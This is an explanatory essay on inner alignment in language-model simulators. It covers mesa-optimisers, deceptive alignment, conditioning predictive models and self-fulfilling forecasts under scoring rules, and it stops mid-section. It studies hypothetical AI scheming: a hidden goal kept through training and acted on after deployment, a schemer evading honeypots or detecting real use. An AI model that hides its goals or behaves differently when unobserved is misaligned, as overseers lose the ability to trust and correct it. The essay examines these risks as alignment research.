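# Inner alignment in simulators: how training a model only to predict could produce an optimiser with its own goals

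## Prediction training, simulators and internal optimisers

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it only to make these predictions, using a vast collection of writing, and then train it further to turn it into a chatbot or a coding agent. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, developed around systems that choose actions because they lead to some goal. A text predictor does not look much like such a system. It will write a poisoner's lines and then the detective's, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it favours either character.

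Some researchers find this reassuring. Others answer that it describes only the network's outward behaviour. They argue that training on prediction might produce a goal-directed process inside the network, and that this process might predict text accurately because doing so happens to serve its goal. Whether that could happen depends a good deal on how the training works.

### From random weights to a base model

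Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The scores depend on the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network.

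The weights start out random. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, given the words "The capital of France is", assigns "Paris" a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, about what it assigns to "the" or to a semicolon. The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually came next in the text and expresses the error as a single number, the predictive loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

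xₜ is the token at position t, N is the number of tokens, θ stands for all the network's weights, and P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 10.8 if the network gave it a probability of 1 in 50,000, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 0.01 if it gave 0.99.

Next comes the gradient step. For every weight, the program works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and the program moves each weight a little way downhill:

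θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. At the output the effect is easy to picture. The step pushes the score of "Paris" up, and pushes the score of every rival down in proportion to the probability that the rival had received. The program then takes another batch of text and repeats the procedure, over trillions of tokens in a large modern run. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At no point does anybody write down how the network should arrive at its forecasts. SGD keeps whatever changes to the weights lower the loss.

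This loss is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text, including the frequencies of mistakes and lies. Suppose that a phrase continues with one token 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. Predicting 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61, while the overconfident prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.76. Assigning probability 1 to the likelier token gives an infinite loss the first time the other one appears.

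During training, the network predicts each token from existing text. The training process never samples a token from a forecast and feeds it back in, so a forecast never affects the passage that the network has to predict next. The network generates text only when somebody uses it, with a program that samples a token from the forecast, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

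A base model is a language model that has finished prediction training but has not yet been fine-tuned on sample answers or trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards for the model's outputs. The term describes only how the model was trained and leaves open what its weights compute. A predictor is a model whose internal computation aims only at accurate prediction. Every base model has been trained to predict, but it is disputed whether every base model is a predictor.

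### The rule and the characters

In 2022 the researcher who writes as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed the term "simulator" for any model trained on predictive loss, whatever its architecture and whether its data are words, pixels or game moves. Janus compared simulators to the laws of physics. The same laws govern the motion of rocks, weather and people with opposed values, and nobody attributes those people's aims to the laws. In janus's account, a language model is a rule of this kind, which takes a description of a situation and generates a plausible continuation one token at a time. The people and agents it simulates, also called simulacra, appear and disappear as the scene changes. The model can simulate two characters with opposite goals in the same paragraph, and can just as readily generate an accident that prevents both from getting what they want.

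janus concluded from this that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, and named this the prediction orthogonality thesis. It follows from the older orthogonality thesis, which held that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal, and the premise that an observer can in principle predict agents. The model's power sets an upper limit on how competent its characters can be but no lower limit, because getting better at prediction also means getting better at predicting incompetent agents. For example, a strong model that continues the record of a chess game between beginners should put high probability on their blunders.

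janus rejected the idea that the model is an agent whose single goal is to predict text, as an extra hypothesis with the wrong consequences. An agent that valued accurate predictions would have reason to steer a conversation towards text that is easy to predict, to improve itself, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Prediction training doesn't push the network towards any of these behaviours, because its outputs don't affect its later scores. Researchers call a model myopic if it chooses each prediction only for its own accuracy, ignoring any effect on later predictions or on the world. On janus's argument, prediction training should be expected to produce a myopic model.

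*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which builds on janus's work, expresses the contrast in terms of probability. It describes a generative model as having a prior, a distribution over ways the world might be, rather than preferences. The model returns worlds that fit some condition, weighted by how likely they are under that prior. Users steer it by conditioning, which means choosing observations, usually supplied as a prompt, so that the likely continuation is something they want.

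janus claims that a GPT-style model is a simulator to the extent that it is inner-aligned, a condition that summaries tend to omit. Inner-aligned here means roughly that training on prediction produced a system that aims at prediction. The argument from incentives does not establish this. It shows that prediction training gives no reward for caring about the future, but not that training would remove a system that cared about the future anyway and kept this out of its forecasts, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs and not on the reasons for them.

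### Optimisers inside a trained network

The terms for describing that possibility predate the simulator account. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, asked when a learned model would itself be an optimiser and what its objective would be. They were writing about machine learning in general, and a maze is a simpler example than a language model.

A network could be trained to steer a robot through mazes, with a higher score the sooner the robot reaches the exit. One network might score well by using habits it has learned, such as following the left-hand wall. Another might generate several routes for each new maze, evaluate them, and take the best. The second network is doing internal search, and a trained model that runs internal search towards an objective is a mesa-optimiser. SGD is also an optimiser, but it searches among networks, and a mesa-optimiser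 is a network it finds that does its own search.

The mesa-objective is the standard the network's own search uses to compare routes. It might be "ends at the exit". But if a green lamp hangs over the exit in every training maze, a network that judges routes by "ends at the green lamp" gets exactly the same training score, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two objectives.

Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained model pursues the training objective or something else that scored well in training. The lamp-seeking network pursues something else, which shows when someone hangs the lamp in a dead end and the robot drives to it. This failure is worrying because the robot still navigates competently, whereas a network that had failed to learn mazes would bump into walls.

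Outer alignment concerns whether a model that did perfectly on its training objective would do what its makers want. Suppose they want a robot to lead people out of burning buildings, but they train it only to reach the exit. The robot can get a perfect score and leave the people behind. Making sure that the robot has learned its training objective wouldn't fix this, because it is already pursuing exactly that objective.

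Deceptive alignment means performing well in training only because that serves a different goal later. If the lamp-seeking network understood enough to work out that it is in training, and that SGD will alter its objective if it drives to a lamp in a dead end, it would have a reason to drive to exits for as long as training lasts. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this requires the system to have an objective that extends beyond the current update of its weights, some model of the process that is selecting it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. These requirements are demanding for a maze robot, but less obviously so for a network trained on most of what people have written, including texts about training networks.

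*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* points out that a training objective and a mesa-objective are different kinds of function. A training objective ranks whole systems, while a mesa-objective ranks the options one system is choosing between, and it is not clear how to compare the two rankings. For a language model, the training objective is predictive loss, which takes in a complete set of weights and a body of text and returns an average. No network compares complete sets of weights each time it forecasts a token, so a model cannot literally have the training loss as its goal. It is workable to say only that the model's internal standard and the loss favour the same forecasts over some range of texts, and the two could agree on the training texts but disagree on others.

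### Four problems instead of two

Adam Scherlis combined the two vocabularies in *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* (2023), a reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Scherlis accepted Alexander's picture of language models as simulators but not his conclusions about safety. He argued that the simulator and the characters it simulates can each go wrong in two ways. The objective chosen for it can be wrong, or training can find something that doesn't match that objective. This gives four problems, where the older literature had two.

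The makers of a chatbot can choose the wrong objective for its character. In Scherlis's example, a company wants an assistant that always tells the truth, but it trains the assistant on whether answers look truthful and helpful to a hurried contractor, and ends up with a flatterer. A careful observer can notice this, even in the training data, but it is hard to find a better objective that is also easy to evaluate.

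A character can also have motives that are not in the prompt. In Scherlis's story, someone writes a prompt that introduces a friend, Joe, who has answered every question in some obscure science correctly, and asks for Joe's solution to a famous open problem. The model, which is extremely powerful, infers that the likeliest explanation for Joe's record is that he is a schemer building up trust. Scherlis calls this schemer Azazel and makes him want ten trillion paperclips. The model then writes a plan for a paperclip factory that looks like a solution to the problem. Scherlis concedes that the story makes a cynical assumption, that paperclip-obsessed schemers are more common than friendly polymaths.

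A simulator can have the wrong objective even when no character it simulates does. For example, a user types "How do we solve world hunger?" into a base model and gets twenty more similar questions, because a page with one such question often contains a list of them. This may be an excellent prediction, but the user wanted an answer.

Scherlis worried most about inner misalignment of the simulator. If SGD behaves like a search that favours simple programs, it might find one that simulates Azazel, tells him that he is inside a language model, shows him the input text, and outputs whatever he chooses. During training, Azazel works hard to predict each token so that SGD does not discard the program. He also plays all the other characters, including the helpful assistant. Later, when people rely on the model for every important decision, he infers from the prompts that training is over, stops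 predicting, and writes whatever he thinks will turn the economy towards making paperclips.

Azazel appears in two of the four stories, in different roles. In the story about Joe, he is a character behind Joe whom an accurate predictor has inferred from a strange prompt. A different prompt removes him, and his presence doesn't make the model's predictions worse. In the last story, he is behind every prompt and makes the predictions himself. The predictive loss would eventually rise, but only after deployment, when typically nobody is computing it. Scherlis thought such a failure might give few warning signs. He considered inner misalignment mostly a theoretical concern at the time, but one that might become a big problem once models are much more powerful. His story shows that a model can have low training loss and still contain a hidden schemer, but it gives no reason to think SGD would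 find such a program. One reader objected that a clever strategist with an unrelated goal seems far less simple than a program that just predicts text.

Other readers disputed the division itself. One commenter under Scherlis's post preferred to count the case of Joe as an outer alignment problem, and argued that if the model's prior makes Azazel easy to reach by prompting, then accurately matching that prior is an unsafe training goal. This commenter saw the two character problems as the same, since in both a person wanted one character and got another because of some odd interaction between prompt and prior. Another commenter proposed redefining outer alignment of the simulator as specifying exactly which character to simulate, and inner alignment as training the simulator to simulate that character perfectly. The remaining problem would be to find a character whose success would be good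 for the world. Inner alignment of characters would not need a separate category, since it would follow automatically.

Much of this is a question of classification, and Scherlis had partly conceded the point, since he also classed both of his character examples as outer failures of the simulator. The automatic part of the second proposal is somewhat doubtful, however. It works only if the specification picks out a character by what he really wants, but a prompt describes how he has behaved, and Azazel has so far behaved just as an honest Joe would. The new definitions make this difficulty part of "specifying" a character, without reducing it. Which commenter is right makes no difference to the danger inside the simulator itself, because better prompts and better characters don't help if the simulator reading the prompts is the one scheming.

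A further objection in the same thread concerned the word "simulator". The reader who raised it argued that the word describes the model's outward behaviour and doesn't show that the network resembles a program a person would write to simulate something. This objection weakens Scherlis's story, in which a network runs an explicit simulation of a demon. It equally weakens any inference that a model contains nothing but a simulator because it behaves like one.

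### The argument in steps

Scherlis did not explain how training would produce Azazel. Another commenter on his post raised this, using the term "path dynamics" for the question of how and why SGD gets from a random initialisation to Azazel. A related term, "path dependence", is the degree to which the final model depends on its random initialisation and the order in which it learned things, and not only on its final loss.

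The same comment argues that training rewards a network for specific predictions, output through a narrow channel, rather than for having a good world model (an internal representation of the things and processes that produce its data). The network therefore has to find the relevant facts in its world model and translate them into tokens. The commenter expected this to require general-purpose search as models grow more complex, but thought it entirely unclear what objective such a search would end up with.

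One can accept part of this argument without accepting the rest. One participant in the thread guessed, with more than 90% confidence, that training tends towards mesa-optimisation in some weak sense, and with 75% confidence that in GPT-like networks without fine-tuning it does not tend towards mesa-optimisers that act as agents. Neither number is based on a measurement. The disagreement is over the step from having search to having a goal, and numbering the steps of the argument makes that step easier to find.

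1. **The loss is not the goal.** The makers want useful answers or a faithful picture of the world, and the training rewards probability on the next token. A perfect score can leave a gap between the two. This much holds even for a pure predictor with nothing else inside it.

2. **Prediction may need search.** Some text records the results of somebody's planning, for instance a proof or a winning line in chess. If memorised patterns cannot bring the loss down on such text, SGD will favour a network that generates options, evaluates them and keeps the best. Someone who thinks that a very large store of shallow patterns is enough will get off here.

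3. **The search may acquire a goal.** Any search needs a standard for what counts as best. The standard may be nothing more than which token is likeliest in this context, and then the model is still a predictor. Training constrains the standard only through the forecasts that result, though, so another one that yields the same forecasts on the training text would pass as well.

4. **The goal may survive training.** SGD wears away whatever costs accuracy. A goal that regularly spoiled the forecasts would not last. A goal whose pursuit involves predicting accurately for now, in order to do something else later, produces the same low loss as plain prediction, and the loss alone gives SGD little reason to remove it. Whether such a goal would form early enough to be protected in this way, or would lose out to a leaner network that simply predicts, is a separate question.

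5. **The goal may then change the outputs.** A model with such a goal might come to recognise that no further update will follow. It could then optimise against the simulated world, which means choosing outputs by how well their consequences score, for its goal, in its own world model. Up to that moment its predictions may be as good as those of an honest predictor.

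## Why a perfect predictor may still give bad results

Suppose prediction training has produced a model with no hidden schemer inside it, whose forecasts match the frequencies of human writing exactly and whose predictive loss is as low as any model's could be. The model could still give users wrong answers, untrustworthy advice or, on the more worrying accounts, text of the kind a hostile AI would write. It could do all this without searching for anything or having a goal.

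### What the lowest loss rewards

Call the true probabilities of the possible continuations q, and the model's forecast p. The average loss is then the sum of two quantities:

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy, −Σ q(x) log q(x), which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], which measures how far the forecast departs from the true probabilities. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. As long as the forecast has no effect on q, the model cannot change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the model reports the true distribution. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the logarithmic score as an example and note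 that it is the usual training loss of large language models with the sign reversed.

But predicting how often people write something is different from predicting whether it is true. Suppose that 70% of the writers who answer some question online give the same wrong answer, and 30% give the right one. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.611 nats per answer (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A model that puts 99% on the right answer and 1% on the wrong one has an average loss of 0.7 × 4.605 + 0.3 × 0.010 = 3.227 nats, more than five times as much. If training continued from this second model, each gradient step would, on average, lower the right answer's score in proportion to the gap between the model's probability for that answer and 0.30, until the model gave it only 30% of the time.

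Sampling from the matching model gives the wrong answer seven times in ten, and always taking the most likely answer, in the hope of filtering out noise, gives the wrong one every time. The model may well represent the correct answer internally, since it also has to predict the careful writers, but the loss does not reward it for identifying that answer as correct.

A different prompt can improve the answers without changing the model's weights. Suppose a fifth of the writers are specialists who answer correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 15% of the time, which again makes 30% overall. If the prompt reads like a page from a specialist's textbook, the forecast with the lowest loss gives the right answer a probability of 90%.

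In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution, which is roughly what a document with that heading would have contained at the time. They then presented the same heading as the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, and the model wrote an introduction in which it described the report as a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only the kind of claim such a report would contain. The model had also been fine-tuned, so the example is at most weak evidence about pure predictors.

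### The author behind the prompt

An accurate predictor treats a prompt as evidence about who is writing, as in Scherlis's story about Joe. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn imagined a prompt in which Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher, answers questions, and does well on a set of research tasks. She might be as able and helpful as she seems, but she might also be an overconfident human who got lucky, or a paperclip maximiser pretending to be helpful until it no longer needs people.

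Extra evidence can make the lucky human less likely. Jermyn suggested adding 132 theorems that Alice has proved, or, better, solutions to 47 open problems that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed. As with Joe, this evidence doesn't help distinguish the helpful Alice from the schemer, because both would produce correct proofs. If the model initially assigns an honest prodigy fifty times the probability of a schemer, the proofs leave that ratio unchanged.

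To tell a schemer from a helpful researcher, a user needs a situation in which they would behave differently. Jermyn proposed a honeypot, a prompt describing a world in which people have bound themselves to hand control of all military hardware to any superhuman AI that passes a test, even though this would greatly harm humanity. Alice should take the offer only if she is a schemer. The user can then ask the model what people in that world observe to find out whether Alice has taken over.

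Jermyn also saw how a honeypot could fail. The schemer might find the offer too good to be true and conclude that she is in a simulation. She might also be too patient for a honeypot to expose, committing herself only to subtle harm, such as nudging human culture towards paperclips over a million years, or waiting for some rare event in the news. All of this reasoning concerns an idealised model that stays accurate whatever the prompt, and Jermyn gave no measurements of how often a real model infers a schemer.

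### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues extended the problem of authorship to text written by AI. In 1990, an expert's best guess about an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been that exceptional humans played it, but by 2022 it would have been that a computer did. The same shift could happen with research papers as AI systems become more capable and publish more. A prompt that describes a paper as outstanding would then be evidence that an AI wrote the paper.

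A GPT-3.5 model wrote an essay on the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When the question of authorship was placed at the top of the essay instead, the model named somebody called Sophia. This is a small sign that the text a model has written may change its estimate of who the author is, although fine-tuning might have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

A perfect predictor can be dangerous when it predicts text written by an AI with hostile aims. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to have found one by then. It is also unlikely that a hostile superintelligence exists and has published a false solution to manipulate its readers. An accurate predictor has to judge which is more likely, and it may output the false solution. It does not need to be a superintelligence,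 or to have seen one in its training data, to do this. Hubinger and colleagues compared it to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write, and such a researcher's advice would be unsafe to follow.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and that such an AI would fake whatever observations the prompt describes. If ordinary human work would produce those observations with probability 1 in 100, the hostile AI accounts for about 1% of the model's continuations. If human work would produce them with probability 1 in 10,000, the AI accounts for half, and at 1 in a million it accounts for 99%. The model will therefore mostly return the AI's output when the probability of human work producing the observations is below 1 in 10,000, the probability that the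 AI exists. It is a strong assumption that the AI would fake exactly these observations. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the threshold falls to 1 in a million.

This also threatens the usefulness of the whole approach. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that, without some remedy, a predictor would help only where help wasn't needed. Predictions of the future are dangerous to read if hostile AIs are likely to appear. If such AIs are unlikely, the predictions are safe, but the future was probably going to be safe anyway.

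### Careful conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues proposed choosing conditions under which a human author is much likelier than an AI. This is difficult because a user can condition only on observations. They compared a predictor to a model that forecasts what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A user can supply a news report that says no advanced AI exists, but the model may still predict a world where one does, because a capable enough AI could have planted the report.

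They recommended predicting humans who do difficult work in a world without powerful AIs. One way is to ask only about the near future, before anyone is likely to have built such a system. But a finished solution that appears within months is also less likely to be human work, which brings back the risk that the model will predict an AI's output. Another way is to condition on events that would slow AI down, such as the loss of chip factories, a breakdown in trade, or even a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events only have to be reasonably likely by the model's estimate, and they don't have to be desirable.

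A developer could also train only on text from before powerful AI was likely, and ask only about that period. This lowers the minimum probability the model gives to a text being AI-written, but it discards a lot of data. Filtering AI-written text out of the training set might teach the model to predict only human-written text, but a hostile AI could get around this by persuading humans to write what it wants.

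Splitting the research into many separate, fairly plausible requests does not remove the risk. If each request has an independent 1% chance of returning work by a hostile author, the user should expect to meet one within about a hundred requests. Feeding each answer into the next prompt does not help either, because five years of research is less probable if it appears overnight than if it takes the full five years, and every further round makes the situation stranger.

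Hubinger and colleagues therefore advised against asking for more than the model can do, since a more ambitious request makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the work. They also accepted an upper limit, because if no conceivable group of humans could do the task, a good predictor will attribute the result to an AI whatever else the prompt contains. They hoped that work below this limit, roughly what very capable people could achieve in several years under ideal conditions, would be enough to help align the next generation of systems.

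They thought prompts could not solve one problem. The model might give some weight to the possibility that its training data come from a simulation, in which case its forecasts would depend on what it expects the simulation's operators to do. A prompt could not rule this out, because anything a user puts in it could also happen inside a simulation. They thought that being confident about whether a model reasons this way would probably require tools for inspecting what it has learned about how its data are collected.

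### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The proof that an honest forecast minimises the loss assumed that q was fixed, which fails when people read the forecast and act on it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth, rather than one that merely turns out true.

Suppose that a website publishes a model's forecast of a petrol shortage, and that drivers who read it fill their tanks. Announcing a probability p makes the shortage happen with probability

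f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

A forecast is self-consistent if the announced probability equals the one that results from announcing it. Here the only self-consistent forecast is p = 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, the same as predicting a fair coin toss. Announcing 0.05 instead makes the shortage 9.5% likely. This understates the risk by almost half, but the expected loss is only 0.331 nats.

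The loss falls because the entropy falls. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the divergence from zero to 0.017 nats, because the forecast is now slightly wrong, but it lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.314 nats, because calm drivers make the outcome much easier to predict. Announcing about 1.3% gives the lowest loss, 0.280 nats, and makes the shortage 6.1% likely. The accurate forecast of 0.5 is a local maximum of the loss, so a small move in either direction reduces it. Announcing 95% gives the same loss as announcing 5%, 0.331 nats, even though the shortage then happens nine times out of ten, because the loss measures how predictable the outcome is and doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted it.

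Hubinger and colleagues worried about the same incentive on a larger scale. Very predictable worlds are usually not good ones, and they note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. The danger is reduced somewhat because people don't carry out plans when the forecast shows them ending in disaster. But the model would then have to find futures that are predictable and also look good to the people reading the forecast, which gives little protection if those people are bad at judging distant futures. People can also bring about an outcome that they dislike. If a trusted model predicts that share prices will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, even though all of them would have preferred a rise.

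### What a different scoring rule can repair

The result in the petrol example does not depend on the logarithm or on convenient numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the world dampens the forecast's influence, exactly one forecast is self-consistent, and some other forecast still scores better. They also showed that if the relation between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. This second result leaves aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

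They simulated random linear relations with five possible outcomes, using a quadratic score instead of the logarithm. Across the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The forecast often has a lot of influence in these toy worlds, so this figure is little guide to how large the error would be in practice.

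With only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. However, the rule may have to reward accuracy very unevenly. By their formula, with the slope of 0.9 from the petrol example and a tolerated error of 0.01, accuracy near a probability of two thirds has to count about 40,000 times as much as accuracy near one half. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about the range that counts least. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages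 it, again for yes-or-no events and in a model that includes audits.

Sometimes any forecast would make itself wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half is wrong because it triggers distancing, and a lower forecast is wrong because it leads officials not to act. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. This works because the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision, which each conditional forecast takes as given.

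Ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when officials use those forecasts to choose between options, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. If social distancing leads to a predictable result and doing nothing leads to an unpredictable one, a forecaster can score well by making doing nothing look worse than it is, since officials will then not try it.

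Boeken and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, scoring the forecaster only on an estimate of the divergence. This removes the entropy from the score, and with it the reward for making the world predictable. In the petrol example, 0.5 would then be the best announcement. However, an unbiased estimate of the divergence for a yes-or-no event requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and most events that people want predicted happen once. The score also ranks all self-consistent forecasts equally, because each has zero divergence.

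How the model learns can matter as much as how it is scored. Suppose the developer records what happened after one announcement, treats those outcomes as fixed, and fits the next forecast to them. This process doesn't search for the world that is easiest to predict. In the petrol example, it raises the forecast from 5% to 9.5%, then to 13.55%, closing a tenth of the remaining distance to 50% each round. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeated fitting of this kind, and the corresponding form of gradient descent, lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

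A self-consistent forecast does not guarantee a good outcome. In a bank run, for example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% can all be self-consistent, because readers withdraw their money when they expect others to. Which forecast repeated fitting reaches then depends on where it starts. It ends at 10% if it starts a little below 60%, and at 90% if it starts a little above.

### Text that people have already written

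These incentives can affect a forecaster only if it takes its own influence into account, and prediction training doesn't reward that because the training texts are already written. If a model in training gave a probability of 1.3% to something that happens half the time, its average loss would be 2.19 nats instead of 0.693, with no benefit to offset the increase.

This is true of the training loss, but researchers disagree about how much it implies for deployment. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Arun Jose argued that training on existing text puts constant pressure on a model not to consider the consequences of its predictions, because considering them would make the predictions worse. Hubinger and colleagues saw no pressure in either direction. The training text contains no case in which the model's forecast changed the outcome, or in which it should have changed the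 outcome but didn't.

I think the two claims fit different models, which would make this less of a contradiction than it looks.

SGD would correct a model that always assumed its forecasts shape the text, because it would predict badly. But a model that estimated its influence in each situation would find that it had none over any training passage, and would make the same forecasts as a model that ignores influence. The two models would have the same training loss, and their forecasts would differ only when somebody published them. The training text contains examples of reasoning about such influence, since people often discuss how their own predictions will affect events.

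Jose's preliminary tests suggested that GPT-3 draws only on a general picture of how humans react to its output, which would be fairly harmless. A more capable model might do the same and then favour self-fulfilling continuations, or it might solve directly for a self-consistent forecast. Jose thought solving directly was more dangerous, because nothing would keep the result close to the ordinary course of events.

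### Myopia and hidden forecasts

A fully myopic model would avoid the problem, since it ignores how a prediction affects both later predictions and the world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes treat ignoring each kind of effect as a separate property of an oracle, by which they mean an AI that only answers questions. They call an oracle myopic, in a narrower sense, if it considers each prediction in isolation, and consequence-blind if it ignores any way its prediction affects the world it is predicting.

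A model with narrow myopia will not steer a conversation towards text that is easy to predict, though janus's agent that valued accurate predictions might. It can still announce 1.3% in the petrol example, because doing so lowers the loss on that same forecast. Rubi and Johannes thought it plausible that many training procedures produce narrow myopia by default, but they knew of no way to make it more likely. They considered consequence-blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default. Consequence-blindness is also difficult to define, because a forecast can affect its outcome through its readers, other AIs that anticipate it, and similar models that reason the same way.

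A developer can hide some forecasts to try to train a model to predict what would happen if nobody read them. In the original proposal for a counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally withholds the answer until the event has happened, and the developer updates the model only on those occasions. Suppose a petrol shortage would occur 5% of the time with no published forecast. The model then learns to announce 5%, rather than a figure chosen to calm drivers. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of a shortage to 9.5%. The forecast was accurate for the case where nobody reads it, but readers may need to know the chance of a shortage after it is published.

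Hidden answers can also leak, because users will probably ask an important question again in other words, and the second answer may influence the event that is supposed to test the first. Training is also slow and expensive, because the model learns only from the few questions whose answers stayed hidden. Jose added that a developer who relies only on existing text has to give up reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that the model might do badly at predicting futures in which people use it.

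The original problem can return when there are several such oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagined OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. Each forecast therefore adjusts to the other, and the only stable result is a self-fulfilling forecast. Having the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist has a similar weakness, because people with an important question would have reason to build another one.

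Hubinger and colleagues considered conditioning on a random number whose value means people should ignore the forecast. They were pessimistic about this, partly because other predictors might still anticipate what the model would have said. They preferred to condition on a world with no powerful AI. This is stricter than excluding hostile authors, so it lowers the prompt's probability and brings it closer to the floor.

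### Whether prediction is misaligned by default

The commenter on Scherlis's post objected that training rewards specific predictions, not a good world model, and called every such set-up "outer-misaligned" by default. The example in which 70% of writers are mistaken supports this as a claim about the loss. A model with a perfect score gives the typical user a wrong answer, so better prediction won't fix this.

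The label "inner aligned" is less informative about how dangerous a predictive model is than it would be for a robot trained to reach an exit. An inner-aligned robot will head for the exit wherever its makers put it. Predictive loss fixes only a distribution over texts, and the user's prompt determines which part of that distribution the model samples from. In Jose's example, the prompt is a request for a lot of paperclips, and the most likely continuation is that somebody buys them from a shop, not that an AI sets out to make as many as possible.

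For this reason, Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* reformulates outer alignment for generative models as two questions: does the loss on text lead the model to learn how the world actually is, and is the distribution it learns favourable? In a favourable distribution, carefully chosen conditions lead to honest researchers and good outcomes rather than to deceptive characters who fit the same description.

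Jose did not expect the difference between text and the world to matter much, because alignment research is probably similar enough to mathematics that a model able to learn one from text could also learn the other. Jose was less sure that the distribution is favourable. A simulated character might care about the real world outside the simulation and behave well until it found signs that the model was in real use, such as the factors of a number that nobody could factor during training. Humans often wonder whether they live in a simulation but rarely act on the idea, whereas a character in a very contrived scenario would have better reasons to act on it.

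Hubinger and colleagues accepted that careless prompts are unsafe but argued that careful ones could make a predictor both useful and safe, up to the limit of what humans could do. On the separate question of inner alignment, they expected prediction to be the easiest objective to get a model to pursue.

How much a prompt can achieve depends on the request. If many specialists have already answered a question correctly in print, a prompt can point to them without describing anything unusual, and "misaligned by default" is then a warning about bad prompts. If the request is for research that nobody has yet managed, the prompt has to describe a situation remarkable enough to produce the research but ordinary enough to stay above the floor, and it may also have to exclude every powerful AI from that situation. These demands conflict, and the user cannot easily tell by how much, because the floor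 depends on the probability the model assigns to a hostile AI, not on the user's own estimate. Hubinger and colleagues thought this probability could be especially hard to extract when the prompt describes an altered present.

Conditioning also relies on the model predicting whatever the prompt makes likely. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* describes simulating a helpful character as an attempt to solve outer alignment that does nothing for inner alignment.

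## Why good prediction might require internal search

One reason to doubt that training produces a pure predictor is that some text may be too hard to predict without internal search. If so, SGD might produce a network that searches, even though nobody intended it to.

### From a world model to a forecast

The commenter under *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* who called prediction training "outer-misaligned" worked out an earlier version of this argument in 2022. In that version, a network sees the first part of a surveillance video and has to predict the rest. Developers can only score something the network derives from its model of the room and the people in it, such as the next frames, so the network also needs some procedure that turns that model into a forecast.

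SGD builds the world model and the rules for forecasting with it at the same time, because each gradient step favours whatever lowers the loss immediately. The network therefore starts with shallow rules that use whatever parts of the world model exist so far, for example that a person walking left will be further left in the next frame. These rules may deepen as the world model does, but they may also stagnate if they already achieve most of the possible reduction in loss, since better rules would then lower it only slightly.

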